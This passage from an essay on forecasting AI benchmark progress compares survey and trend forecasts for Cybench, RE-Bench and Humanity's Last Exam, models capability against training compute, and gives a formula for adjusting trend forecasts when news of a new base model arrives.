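On the first two, the survey and trend forecasts had almost the same errors. Epoch AI suggests that participants underestimated Cybench partly because they didn't extrapolate its trend, but the trend forecast was also too low, by 16 points. The survey did much better than the trend forecast on RE-Bench, but that comparison is uneven. The trend forecast used only results from agents without much tuning, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method didn't account for models that reason for longer.

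Raw scores are riskier to extrapolate than a combined index because they have ceilings and can include one-off gains. The tool-assisted record on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 26.6% in February 2025 to 64.7% in April 2026, or 2.7 points a month. Six more months at that rate would have brought it to 81%, but the record in October was 70.0%. Part of the early rise came from teams giving models search tools for the first time, a step that can't be repeated. A forecaster who knew this had reason to expect a slowdown, though its size would have been hard to estimate.

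Sources can also show what happens if one of them runs out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates capability to training compute *F* by

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* stands for the quality of the methods. The central estimates are 0.168 for *k* and a yearly rise in *b* of about 0.30. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, it contributes 0.168 × ln 4.1 ≈ 0.24, and the total is 0.54, almost exactly the observed trend. If compute only doubled each year, growth would fall to about 0.41, and if it stopped growing, to 0.30. A plain trend line would stay at 0.55 until the slowdown had already appeared in the scores.

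Those figures are uncertain. The value of *k* comes from three families of Llama models, and the contribution of better methods could be from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, depending on the family. Adding up several such estimates also adds up their errors, unless the errors happen to cancel, as Steinhardt's partly did for MATH in 2023.

The two approaches can work together if the forecaster avoids counting anything twice. The closed-book record on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 56.8% in April 2026 to 60.9% in September, and another year at that pace gives 70.7%. Measuring the pace up to October, when the record hadn't moved, gives 69.1%. Both are close to the 70.8% in the worked example, which is a coincidence, since its inputs were invented. Either way, the trend already assumes that new base models will keep arriving about as often as before, so a forecaster should adjust it only for the difference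 from that usual rate:

adjustment = (*K* − *s*) × *d* × (*p* − usual *p*)

In the example, if the usual chance of a new base model is 80%, firm news that one is coming raises the forecast by only 1.0 point, because the trend already includes most of the gain from it. If there is firm news that none is coming, the forecast falls by 3.8 points.
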